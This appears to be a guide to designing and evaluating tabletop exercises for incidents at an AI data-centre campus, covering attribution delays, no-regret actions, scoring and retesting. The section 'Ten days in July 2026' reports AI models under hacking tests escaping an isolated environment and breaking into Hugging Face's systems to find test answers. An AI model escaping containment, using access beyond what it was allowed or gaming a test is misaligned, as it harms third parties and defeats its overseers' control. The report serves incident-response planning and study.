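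For a planner working on an AI cluster, the exercise is mainly useful as evidence that experienced people divide their options by suspect and get stuck. It provides no evidence on how long attribution takes, because the designers chose the week and supplied a confirmed answer. They also deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI, and players who had come to a series about the "day after" artificial general intelligence had some reason to suspect an AI system from the start.

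RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercise only four times, with 50 players in total. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten exercises with 119 participants for a later scenario about an AI-generated virus. The Robot Insurgency groups also differed a lot in seniority. Seven players were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. One group of 12 had no principals and nine junior analysts, while another consisted entirely of current and former officials. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues don't break down the responses by group, so readers can't tell whether former principals were any better at acting under doubt than junior analysts.

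Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in a future run the ability to attribute the attack quickly, to see whether it helps them.

### When doubt holds back retaliation

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, September 2025) describes three games run by CSIS in which certainty about the attacker varied. The researchers examined whether deaths would push officials towards a stronger response to a cyberattack, and at the end of each game they asked the players whether the country was at war.

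| Suspected attacker | Deaths in the scenario | Certainty about the attacker | Players who said "at war" | Responses they discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 | Limited steps, such as more troops in Poland |
| China | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 | Cyber retaliation, and forces to help Taiwan |
| Iran | Thousands | High | All but one | Military strikes |

The Russia game had the most realistic confusion about who had attacked. One private security firm blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another suspected politically motivated hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a view. Some players were willing to accuse Russia anyway, and one said they should be ready to "jump the gun". Others thought they could do little that day without a firmer answer, and asked how they would justify force to allies. In the China game, the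 move against Taiwan seemed to reduce the players' doubts about the attacker, although the technical evidence was still weak.

The results in the table are consistent with certainty leading to retaliation, but the games can't establish this because Iran was also the only suspect that the players didn't regard as a military equal, and its attack killed by far the most people. Harding and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose 30 to 40 more games to separate the causes. What players said while they were deciding is better evidence. In the Russia and China games, they repeatedly gave doubt about who had attacked as a reason to wait.

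Some of that waiting would not have delayed a response. Players with cyber expertise told the Russia group that a cyber response against Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare. A government in that position can start preparing on the first day and decide later whether to go ahead, as long as the preparations don't provoke the suspect.

Experts give conflicting advice on how to respond before an attack is attributed. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* describes a game-theory analysis that recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack is clearly attributable and restraint when it isn't. Harding, in *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, urged Congress to accept more risk, and wants the United States to announce that it will assume any cyberattack on critical infrastructure is intended to be destructive. This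 would save time in a crisis, but it wouldn't help identify the attacker. The assumption could also be wrong, because an event in July 2026 showed that an alarming intrusion can happen without anyone intending it.

### Ten days in July 2026

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers turned out to be AI models that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities. They had escaped from an isolated environment and were looking for the answers to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

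| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The models compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems; nobody yet sees a connection |
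| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces it publicly |

The public answer came ten days after the compromise. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, which would make it 12 days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The analysis showed that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it or who was running it. Hugging Face and OpenAI answered those questions by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys in files its own models had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it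 had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Legal and commercial concerns can easily delay such a comparison, but this one took about a day once OpenAI had something to compare.

On 27 June, a security tool had flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research environment. Staff traced it to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A facilitator can use this by asking the AI developer's player, in the first hour, whether any of the developer's own tests could be causing the trouble, and by requiring the player to name the person who would check.

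Hugging Face acted before it knew the source of the attack. By 16 July it had closed the weaknesses the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen access keys and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their own keys. Each step was as useful against a runaway test as it would have been against a foreign intelligence service.

If the same thing had happened at a power company, officials following Harding's proposed rule would have started by assuming it was a destructive attack. Harding has hostile states in mind, but on 16 July nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out a hostile state. OpenAI (2026) attributes the intrusion to models that were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Most players in the CSIS games said that the attacker's intent didn't matter, while RAND's players wanted to know whether an attack was an accident,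 which now seems wiser.

The ten-day figure comes from one purely digital case. The company responsible had detailed records and was willing to share them. A hostile government would not do that, so an attacker who is hiding could take much longer to identify. But intelligence agencies would probably put far more effort into investigating a burning data centre than into this case.

### What a day of waiting is worth

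Players can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of blaming the wrong attacker. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a response against the wrong attacker costs 100 units, and the probability that officials have identified the right one is 60 per cent on day 1, 70 per cent on day 2 and 90 per cent on day 4. The expected cost of responding on a given day is

(1 − probability of being right) × 100 + daily cost of delay × days waited since day 1.

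| Respond on | Probability of being right | Cost if delay costs 5 a day | Cost if delay costs 10 a day | Cost if delay costs 15 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 60% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Day 2 | 70% | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| Day 4 | 90% | 25 | 40 | 55 |

Waiting until day 4 is best if each day of delay does 5 units of harm, but acting on day 1 is best if it does 15. The break-even is 10 units, because each day adds ten percentage points of certainty, which reduces the expected harm from the 100-unit mistake by 10 units.

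The same reasoning explains why mild responses can come earlier. If a mistaken response costs only 20 units, as a private warning to an ambassador might, the break-even falls to 2. At a delay cost of 5, acting on day 1 has an expected cost of 8, compared with 17 for waiting until day 4. A group that can't agree whether to retaliate may therefore find it easier to agree on a step it can reverse.

The example assumes that certainty grows steadily, which it didn't in the Hugging Face case. Suppose the probability stays at 60 per cent for nine days and jumps to 100 per cent on day 10. Waiting for the answer then means losing 9 × 5 = 45 units, slightly more than the 40 lost by acting at once. Officials can't know in advance when the jump will come, but they can ask investigators which results they expect and when, which is more useful than asking every few hours how sure they are.

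No-regret actions reduce the harm from delay. Suppose they cut the loss from 15 units a day to 5. Without them, the best choice was to act on day 1, with an expected loss of 40. With them, waiting until day 4 has an expected loss of 25, so they are worth taking if they add less than 15 units of loss in total. They also help against an attacker whose aim is delay. In the Red Kraken war game, according to CSIS, the AI playing China measured success more by the time it gained than by permanent damage. An attacker benefits less from that time if ports and data centres can keep working while investigators identify the culprit.

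### No-regret actions on the fictional campus

RAND's players were thinking about a whole country, and they could overlook how expensive an action can be for a single site. Isolating the fictional campus from the outside world would idle the 250,000 chips that serve customers, at a cost of $750,000 an hour. Doing so before 1:30 a.m. on Saturday would also interrupt the backup of the newest checkpoint. Isolation might still be the right decision, but the players should consider these effects before making it.

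| Action | Why it helps whoever is responsible | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Check temperatures by hand | The halls need safe cooling even if the sensors merely broke | Staff time, and some risk to the people who go in |
| Copy the newest checkpoint to a site the developer has verified | A fire destroys it just as an attacker would | Another copy to guard |
| Replace passwords and access keys | Stolen ones stop working | Some staff lose access for an hour or two |
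| Copy the control computers' data before rebuilding them | Investigators and insurers will both want it | A later restart |
| Disconnect the control systems from outside networks | An intruder loses remote control | Engineers in other cities can't see the cooling |
| Isolate the whole campus | It stops theft and keeps an uncontrolled AI system from spreading | Customers lose service, and off-site backups stop |

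The actions in the upper rows have almost no downside. The last two need a time limit and a person who can reverse them. None of the actions requires anyone to name a suspect, so the operator can take them while the government is still debating who was responsible. Replacing every password would alert an intruder, so the player representing federal investigators may ask for an hour's delay.

For each action, players should ask whether they would still have wanted to take it if there had been no attacker. This is a harder test than checking it against RAND's list of suspects. Copying the checkpoint passes easily, but isolating the campus for three days because of a faulty sensor does not.

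### When to tell the players, and whether to

Designers sometimes tell players who the attacker is. The Naval War College (2017) did so for every attack in a game on critical infrastructure, and acknowledged that this sacrificed realism to explore its research question. This suits exercises about repairs or cooperation between companies. It defeats the purpose of an exercise about making decisions under doubt, because players who know the attacker's identity will stop looking for steps that work without it.

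In most exercises on an AI cluster, the urgent decisions should come before any finding about the attacker. Later findings should be partial, each with a named source and a stated confidence level. Planners could add these three to the example schedule, between the existing decisions.

| Wall clock (scenario time) | Who receives it | What they learn | What note-takers should watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
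| 130 (20:20) | Local police and fire | Footprints suggest that at least two people were at the fence | Whether anyone assumes they also tampered with the control systems |
| 145 (hour 28) | National security staff, communications | A private security firm publicly blames a foreign state for the false temperatures, with "high confidence" | Whether anyone asks what the firm's evidence is |
| 185 (hour 60) | National cyber agency | A second firm blames criminals; the agency leans towards the foreign state, with low confidence, and has no view on the substation | Whether the minister hears about the doubts |

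None of these forces a decision, so they need no timer. They are meant to tempt players into an early conclusion and show who objects.

Firm attribution takes too long to fit into the 72 hours. Even at turn 3's speed of 48 times real time, ten days would take five hours of play. Designers who want to reveal the attacker should jump ahead a week between turns, as RAND did. The jump tests whether players who learn they were wrong can change course, including by withdrawing a public accusation. The reveal needs its own turn, because players who get the answer in the last ten minutes learn only whether they guessed correctly.

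There is a good case for never telling players who carried out the attack. Once they know, they tend to judge every earlier decision by the answer, and someone who guessed luckily looks wiser than someone who weighed the evidence. Players who expect an answer also start looking for clues to what the scriptwriter intended, which doesn't help them prepare for a real crisis. After a real attack, officials may remain unsure for months, so the exercise should let them practise explaining that uncertainty to the public.

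The drawback is that players may leave frustrated, and some will suspect that the designers had no answer. The organisers also learn nothing about how players would handle a confirmed attacker.

The debrief can make up for some of this. The facilitator reads out three possible endings in turn, each attributing the attack to a different source, for example a foreign state, a criminal group with help from an employee, and another company's AI test that went wrong. After each ending, the players have five minutes to mark which of their decisions they would undo. This takes 15 of the 40 minutes. Any decision they would keep in all three cases can go into the site's emergency plan as a no-regret action, with the name of the person who may order it.

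## Recording results and judging whether the exercise worked

Players tend to remember their decisions as better informed than they were, so a useful debrief depends on notes that observers made during play.

For each inject, observers should record, in wall-clock minutes, when it arrived and when a named person said what they wanted done. It also helps to note when somebody first asked a relevant question, because a group that spent six minutes waiting for an answer did better than one that spent six minutes arguing about who should ask.

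Next to the time of each decision, the observer writes who made it and on what authority, such as a clause in the emergency plan or a contract. If the site manager decided because nobody objected, the observer writes that down, as it is an important finding. The observer also notes any fact the players lacked, who knew it and whether anyone asked that person.

Unchallenged assumptions are harder to notice because players rarely say them aloud. The organisers can list the likely ones beforehand, using the facilitators' account of what really happened. On the fictional campus, players will probably assume that the large data transfer is a theft and that the generators will stay on. Observers then only have to note who acted on each assumption and who questioned it.

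One paper reviewed by Vykopal and colleagues divides facilitators' mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. If a facilitator lets slip that the transfer is harmless, the players' quick decision can't be counted as evidence, and the slip should be recorded in the notes.

### A scoring sheet and two invented teams

Another paper in that review proposes that observers rate five aspects of performance (timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness) in each of four phases, from noticing a problem to acting on it. That makes 20 ratings per goal, or 200 for an afternoon with ten decisions. A shorter sheet gives one point per item for each decision:

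| Item | Give a point if |
|---|---|
| Time | A named person decided before the window closed |
| Authority | A written plan, contract or law let that person decide |
| Missing fact | Someone asked whoever held the fact that mattered most |
| Assumption | Someone questioned the main assumption aloud |
| Handover | The people affected heard the decision before the next inject |

Suppose two teams, North and South, play the five decisions in turn 1 of the example schedule.

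| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to decide | 2.4 minutes | 6 minutes, with one decision missed |
| Time | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Authority | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Missing fact | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assumption | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Handover | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Total | 12 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

North was more than twice as fast as South, but when the data transfer appeared, its AI developer blocked it after two minutes without asking anyone what it was. The transfer was a backup, so blocking it left the newest checkpoint stored only in the building, where a fire would cost the developer $108 million in repeated training. South's developer asked the infrastructure team about the transfer in the first minute, learned six minutes later what it was, and let it run.

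If the transfer had been a theft, North's decision would have looked right, so the sheet gives no points for guessing correctly. North could have blocked the transfer at once and still earned the point for the missing fact by asking afterwards, because it could have let the transfer resume.

The after-action report should give the scores for the five lines separately, because a total hides failures like South's. South was still asking about the temperature in hall 2 when the chips shut themselves down and customers lost service without warning. The report should also put any decision that endangered people at the top, whatever the team scored.

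Two observers should fill in the sheet independently. If they disagree about many of the 25 points, the organisers need to define the items more clearly before comparing teams.

### From the debrief to a retest

*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) points out that the hot wash is meant to lead into further reflection. After the players work through the three possible endings, the example schedule leaves about two minutes for each of the twelve seats. Players should first write down one fact they needed and one decision they would change. The most junior player should speak first, because otherwise the others may just agree with the chief executive. Observers can settle disputed facts while everyone is still in the room.

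For each finding, the after-action report should describe what the players did, what the plan required and why the difference matters. The improvement plan then turns the findings into work. Each item needs one named owner with the budget to fix it, as in this example:

| Gap | Correction | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognised the backup | Give the security chief a list of approved backup addresses | Developer's head of infrastructure | 30 days | At 1 a.m., the chief has five minutes to identify an address |
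| The utility rang a manager who was asleep | Set up a duty number with two people behind it | Site manager | 14 days | The utility rings on a Saturday night |
| Nobody knew whether doors stay locked without the network | Test each type of lock and write down the result | Operator's facilities engineer | 60 days | Disconnect one door during maintenance |
| The fire commander hadn't heard of checkpoints | Add a one-page briefing to the fire service's site plan | Developer's emergency planner | 90 days | A different fire officer plays the next exercise |

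The retest is the step organisations most often skip. In 2012 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that FEMA was not completing and validating its corrections from national exercises. The inspector general found that fewer than 40 per cent were complete, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized* (2012). *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012) recommends validating each completed correction in a later exercise or a real event.

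GAO's *Emergency Preparedness* (2014), an audit by Congress's watchdog, lists 179 corrections that five departments identified from the national exercises of 2010 and 2011. The departments had closed 171 of them, but "closed" could also mean that a department had dropped the correction or that it no longer applied, and the records often didn't show which. After Hurricane Sandy, the same departments closed 63 of 102 corrections in about two years. One item still open from 2010 was to "examine methods to connect fire departments", which is so vague that it's hard to tell when the work is complete. An improvement plan should therefore describe results that someone can test, and count completed, retested and dropped corrections separately.

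In 2020 GAO reported that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29 per cent of the disasters from 2017 to 2019, and had no formal way to track corrections. Legis1, a political news service, reports that the department has since set up a tracking system, but the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to check how well it works. Self-assessment is a poor substitute, as officials in nine of ten states told GAO that their self-assessments under the national incident management system were perfunctory.

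### Whether tabletops improve a real response

The best evidence on whether an exercise worked comes from Manchester. On 22 March 2017, 108 people from the health services took part in Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop that used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. A week later, Exercise Socrates tested the plan in real time, with hospitals receiving simulated patients. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment.

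Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to that attack or to two others in London. Five of the 13 who had attended the tabletop said it made a difference to their response, compared with 24 of the 28 who had attended the live exercise. Among people who had attended only one of the two, the figures were two of five for the tabletop and 19 of 20 for the live exercise. The tabletop was mainly for commanders, and most respondents had hands-on roles, which may explain some of the gap.

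Staff who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared than those who hadn't. But the two groups rated their own performance almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94, a difference that chance could easily explain. Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, but that claim is too strong for a study based on staff's own reports. Some of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped to test the plan in the exercises.

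The interviews are more convincing than the ratings because they describe specific decisions. One participant said that managers would not have used the new plan on the night of the bombing without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. Because they used it, ambulance controllers didn't have to ring each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. Staff had also fixed some simple problems in the 54 days between Socrates and the bombing. Under CISA's timetable for after-action reports, the final report could still have been unfinished by then, so organisers should send urgent corrections to the people responsible for them the morning after an exercise.

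Few studies track participants once they return to work. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies that met their criteria. Ten measured participants' reactions and ten measured learning, but only two measured later behaviour and three measured results for the organisation. The Manchester study is counted in both of the last two groups, but the scenario Prashanth and colleagues list for it is the one from the live exercise, so the evidence for tabletops is even weaker than these counts suggest.

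Participants' confidence is a particularly poor measure of whether an exercise worked. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* reports that average confidence among 18 trainee doctors rose from 2 to 4 out of 5, while knowledge scores rose only from 63 to 64 per cent. *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation in coastal Karnataka* reports that scores did rise among 78 people in southern India, but their training also included lectures. Research on cyber tabletops is weaker still. Six of the 14 papers that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed evaluated the exercise itself, and none reported a specific research method for doing so.

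Some indirect evidence suggests that it is important to test response plans. Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach* reports that after hackers broke into a US federal agency, CISA found that the agency's response plan was outdated and untested, which delayed outside help. A tabletop exercise might well have revealed that problem, though an agency with an outdated plan probably has other weaknesses too.

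Other problems appear only when people have to act. Idaho National Laboratory's *Does practice make perfect?* (2024) describes Liberty Eclipse, in which utilities defend an isolated power system on a New York island against live attackers. The exercise exposed gaps in how teams carried out good plans under pressure. An operator should therefore test the most important corrections in a live exercise.

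### Objections to the method

Critics are partly right that the scriptwriter determines a tabletop's findings, and this may help explain why GridEx keeps producing similar advice. The scriptwriter can decide that the phones fail, but not whether the players know another number. Someone who didn't write the script should review the findings and remove any that the players had no chance of avoiding.

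The players are often willing experts rather than the officials they play, a problem that also affected RAND's runs. An expert playing a minister may describe what a minister should do rather than what one would do. This matters little for a finding that two agencies have conflicting procedures, but a lot for a prediction of what the government would choose. The organisers can put the two or three hardest decisions to the real office-holder afterwards, without revealing what the group chose, and compare the answers.

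Small samples are a serious problem for claims about how often something happens. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that most supposedly analytic wargames they have reviewed lack enough control runs and an adequate measure of statistical significance. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory. One session is still enough to show that a particular site has no one who can accept the utility's offer of power. It can't show that other sites are safe. If a problem never appears in *n* similar, independent sessions, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is

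1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the problem doesn't appear in four sessions, it could still affect up to 53 per cent of teams; if it doesn't appear in 31, that limit falls to 9 per cent. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) draws on 31 exercises with US health departments, so a larger series is possible. But making the sessions similar enough to compare also makes them somewhat less realistic, as the wargamer's trilemma predicts.

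Sponsors may also want a particular answer. An operator would like to hear that its site is ready, and a company that sells drone detectors that sites need them. Organisers can name the sponsors, fix the scoring sheet before play and have observers from another organisation keep the notes. These steps make it harder to skew the results, but the sponsor can still influence them through its choice of scenario.

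Teams that play repeatedly may get better at the game without getting better at their jobs. The retest should give them the same decision but change the underlying facts. For example, the large transfer could be a real theft, in which case a team that had only memorised "let the transfer run" would lose the model weights. Alternatively, the screen could be right and the technician's thermometer broken.

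### AI models as players and adversaries

AI models can play a scenario hundreds of times, which seems to solve the problem of small samples. In the best-known comparison with human players, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models that are now old. In each simulated game, one model wrote the whole team's discussion and chose its actions.

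GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer, more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The results on aggression were mixed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon pick targets, but all three models also had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire unless fired upon. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of later models in nuclear crises, oversimplifies these results when it describes the 2024 models as significantly more aggressive than the experts.

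The simulated discussions were a bigger obstacle to replacing a tabletop exercise. The simulated players rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did. An exercise about a damaged data centre depends on a fire officer and an engineer wanting different things, so these simulations would have left out the main difficulty.

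Roles did affect the results in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024). Its free software, Snow Globe, gives each player a separate AI agent that answers in free text. When both leaders were told to avoid war at all costs, 1 of 20 games ended in armed conflict, compared with 14 of 20 when both put other national goals first. Roles may have mattered here because the agents received explicit goals instead of a background. Hogan and Brennen warn against relying heavily on the raw probabilities.

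Later work has tested AI as an opponent for people. In November 2025, 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a version of ChatGPT playing Russia in an Arctic crisis. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) reports that the AI combined military, legal and media pressure coherently and created dilemmas that divided the allies. For example, when Norway tried to board a Russian drilling platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations and released staged footage.

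Experts on Russia found this adversary too rational, with none of the volatility they expect from the Kremlin. Its instructions penalised escalation, which probably contributed. Players and experts also couldn't tell why it chose its moves. Wolfe recommends a decision audit each turn, in which the AI lists the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. The audit would help a facilitator spot a senseless move, but *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) cautions against treating such private reasoning as a reliable account of how a model thinks.

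Small changes to a game can matter as much as the choice of model. League and Dawson had AI players run a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the goal caused the change. They also point out that running one model a thousand times measures its bias precisely but doesn't remove it. Comparing several models can reveal differences in their biases, but only a comparison with something outside the models can show which is closest to human behaviour.

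For an exercise on an AI cluster, models are most useful before the players arrive. A planner could run the example schedule 200 times overnight with several models to look for contradictory facts, and for injects that every model answers in the same easy way. Nobody should use these runs to estimate how many site managers would block the transfer. If the script contains details of a real site, the planner should use a model that runs on the organisation's own machines, which Snow Globe supports.

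### What to publish

The US government's current National Level Exercise concerns the consequences of cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure. It began in April 2026 and will end in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). The government doesn't release the results of these exercises, so data centre operators who don't take part may learn little from it.

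CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022) shows that a more open approach is possible. More than 2,000 people took part in this national cyber exercise in March 2022, and CISA published its after-action report that August. The report outlines the scenario and gives five findings without blaming any company. The most valuable finding, that national plans had little influence on how private companies responded, is awkward for the government. Another, that organisations should review their response plans and train staff on them, is safe to publish but too general to be very useful.

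A secret companion exercise ran alongside. Its players practised "tear-line" sharing, in which an agency separates the unclassified part of a report so that it can pass that part on. Organisers of a data centre exercise could write their report the same way from the start, with different rules for each kind of material:

| Material | When to release it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives, fictional scenario and scoring sheet | At once | Others can run the same exercise and compare results |
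| Decision times and scores | After pooling results from several sites | With so few frontier clusters, readers could identify a single site |
| A gap and its correction | After the correction passes its retest | Attackers learn only about a weakness that no longer exists |
| Numbers of corrections done, retested and dropped | Every year | Outsiders can see whether the exercise changed anything |
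| Real layouts, battery times, contact lists and who said what | Never | They help attackers or discourage players from speaking freely |

If other sites probably have the same gap, the organisers should tell their operators privately straight away, because waiting for one site's retest would leave the others exposed. Even when the campus is fictional, the organisers have to check the players' answers before releasing them, because a site manager asked how long the batteries last may give the real site's figure.
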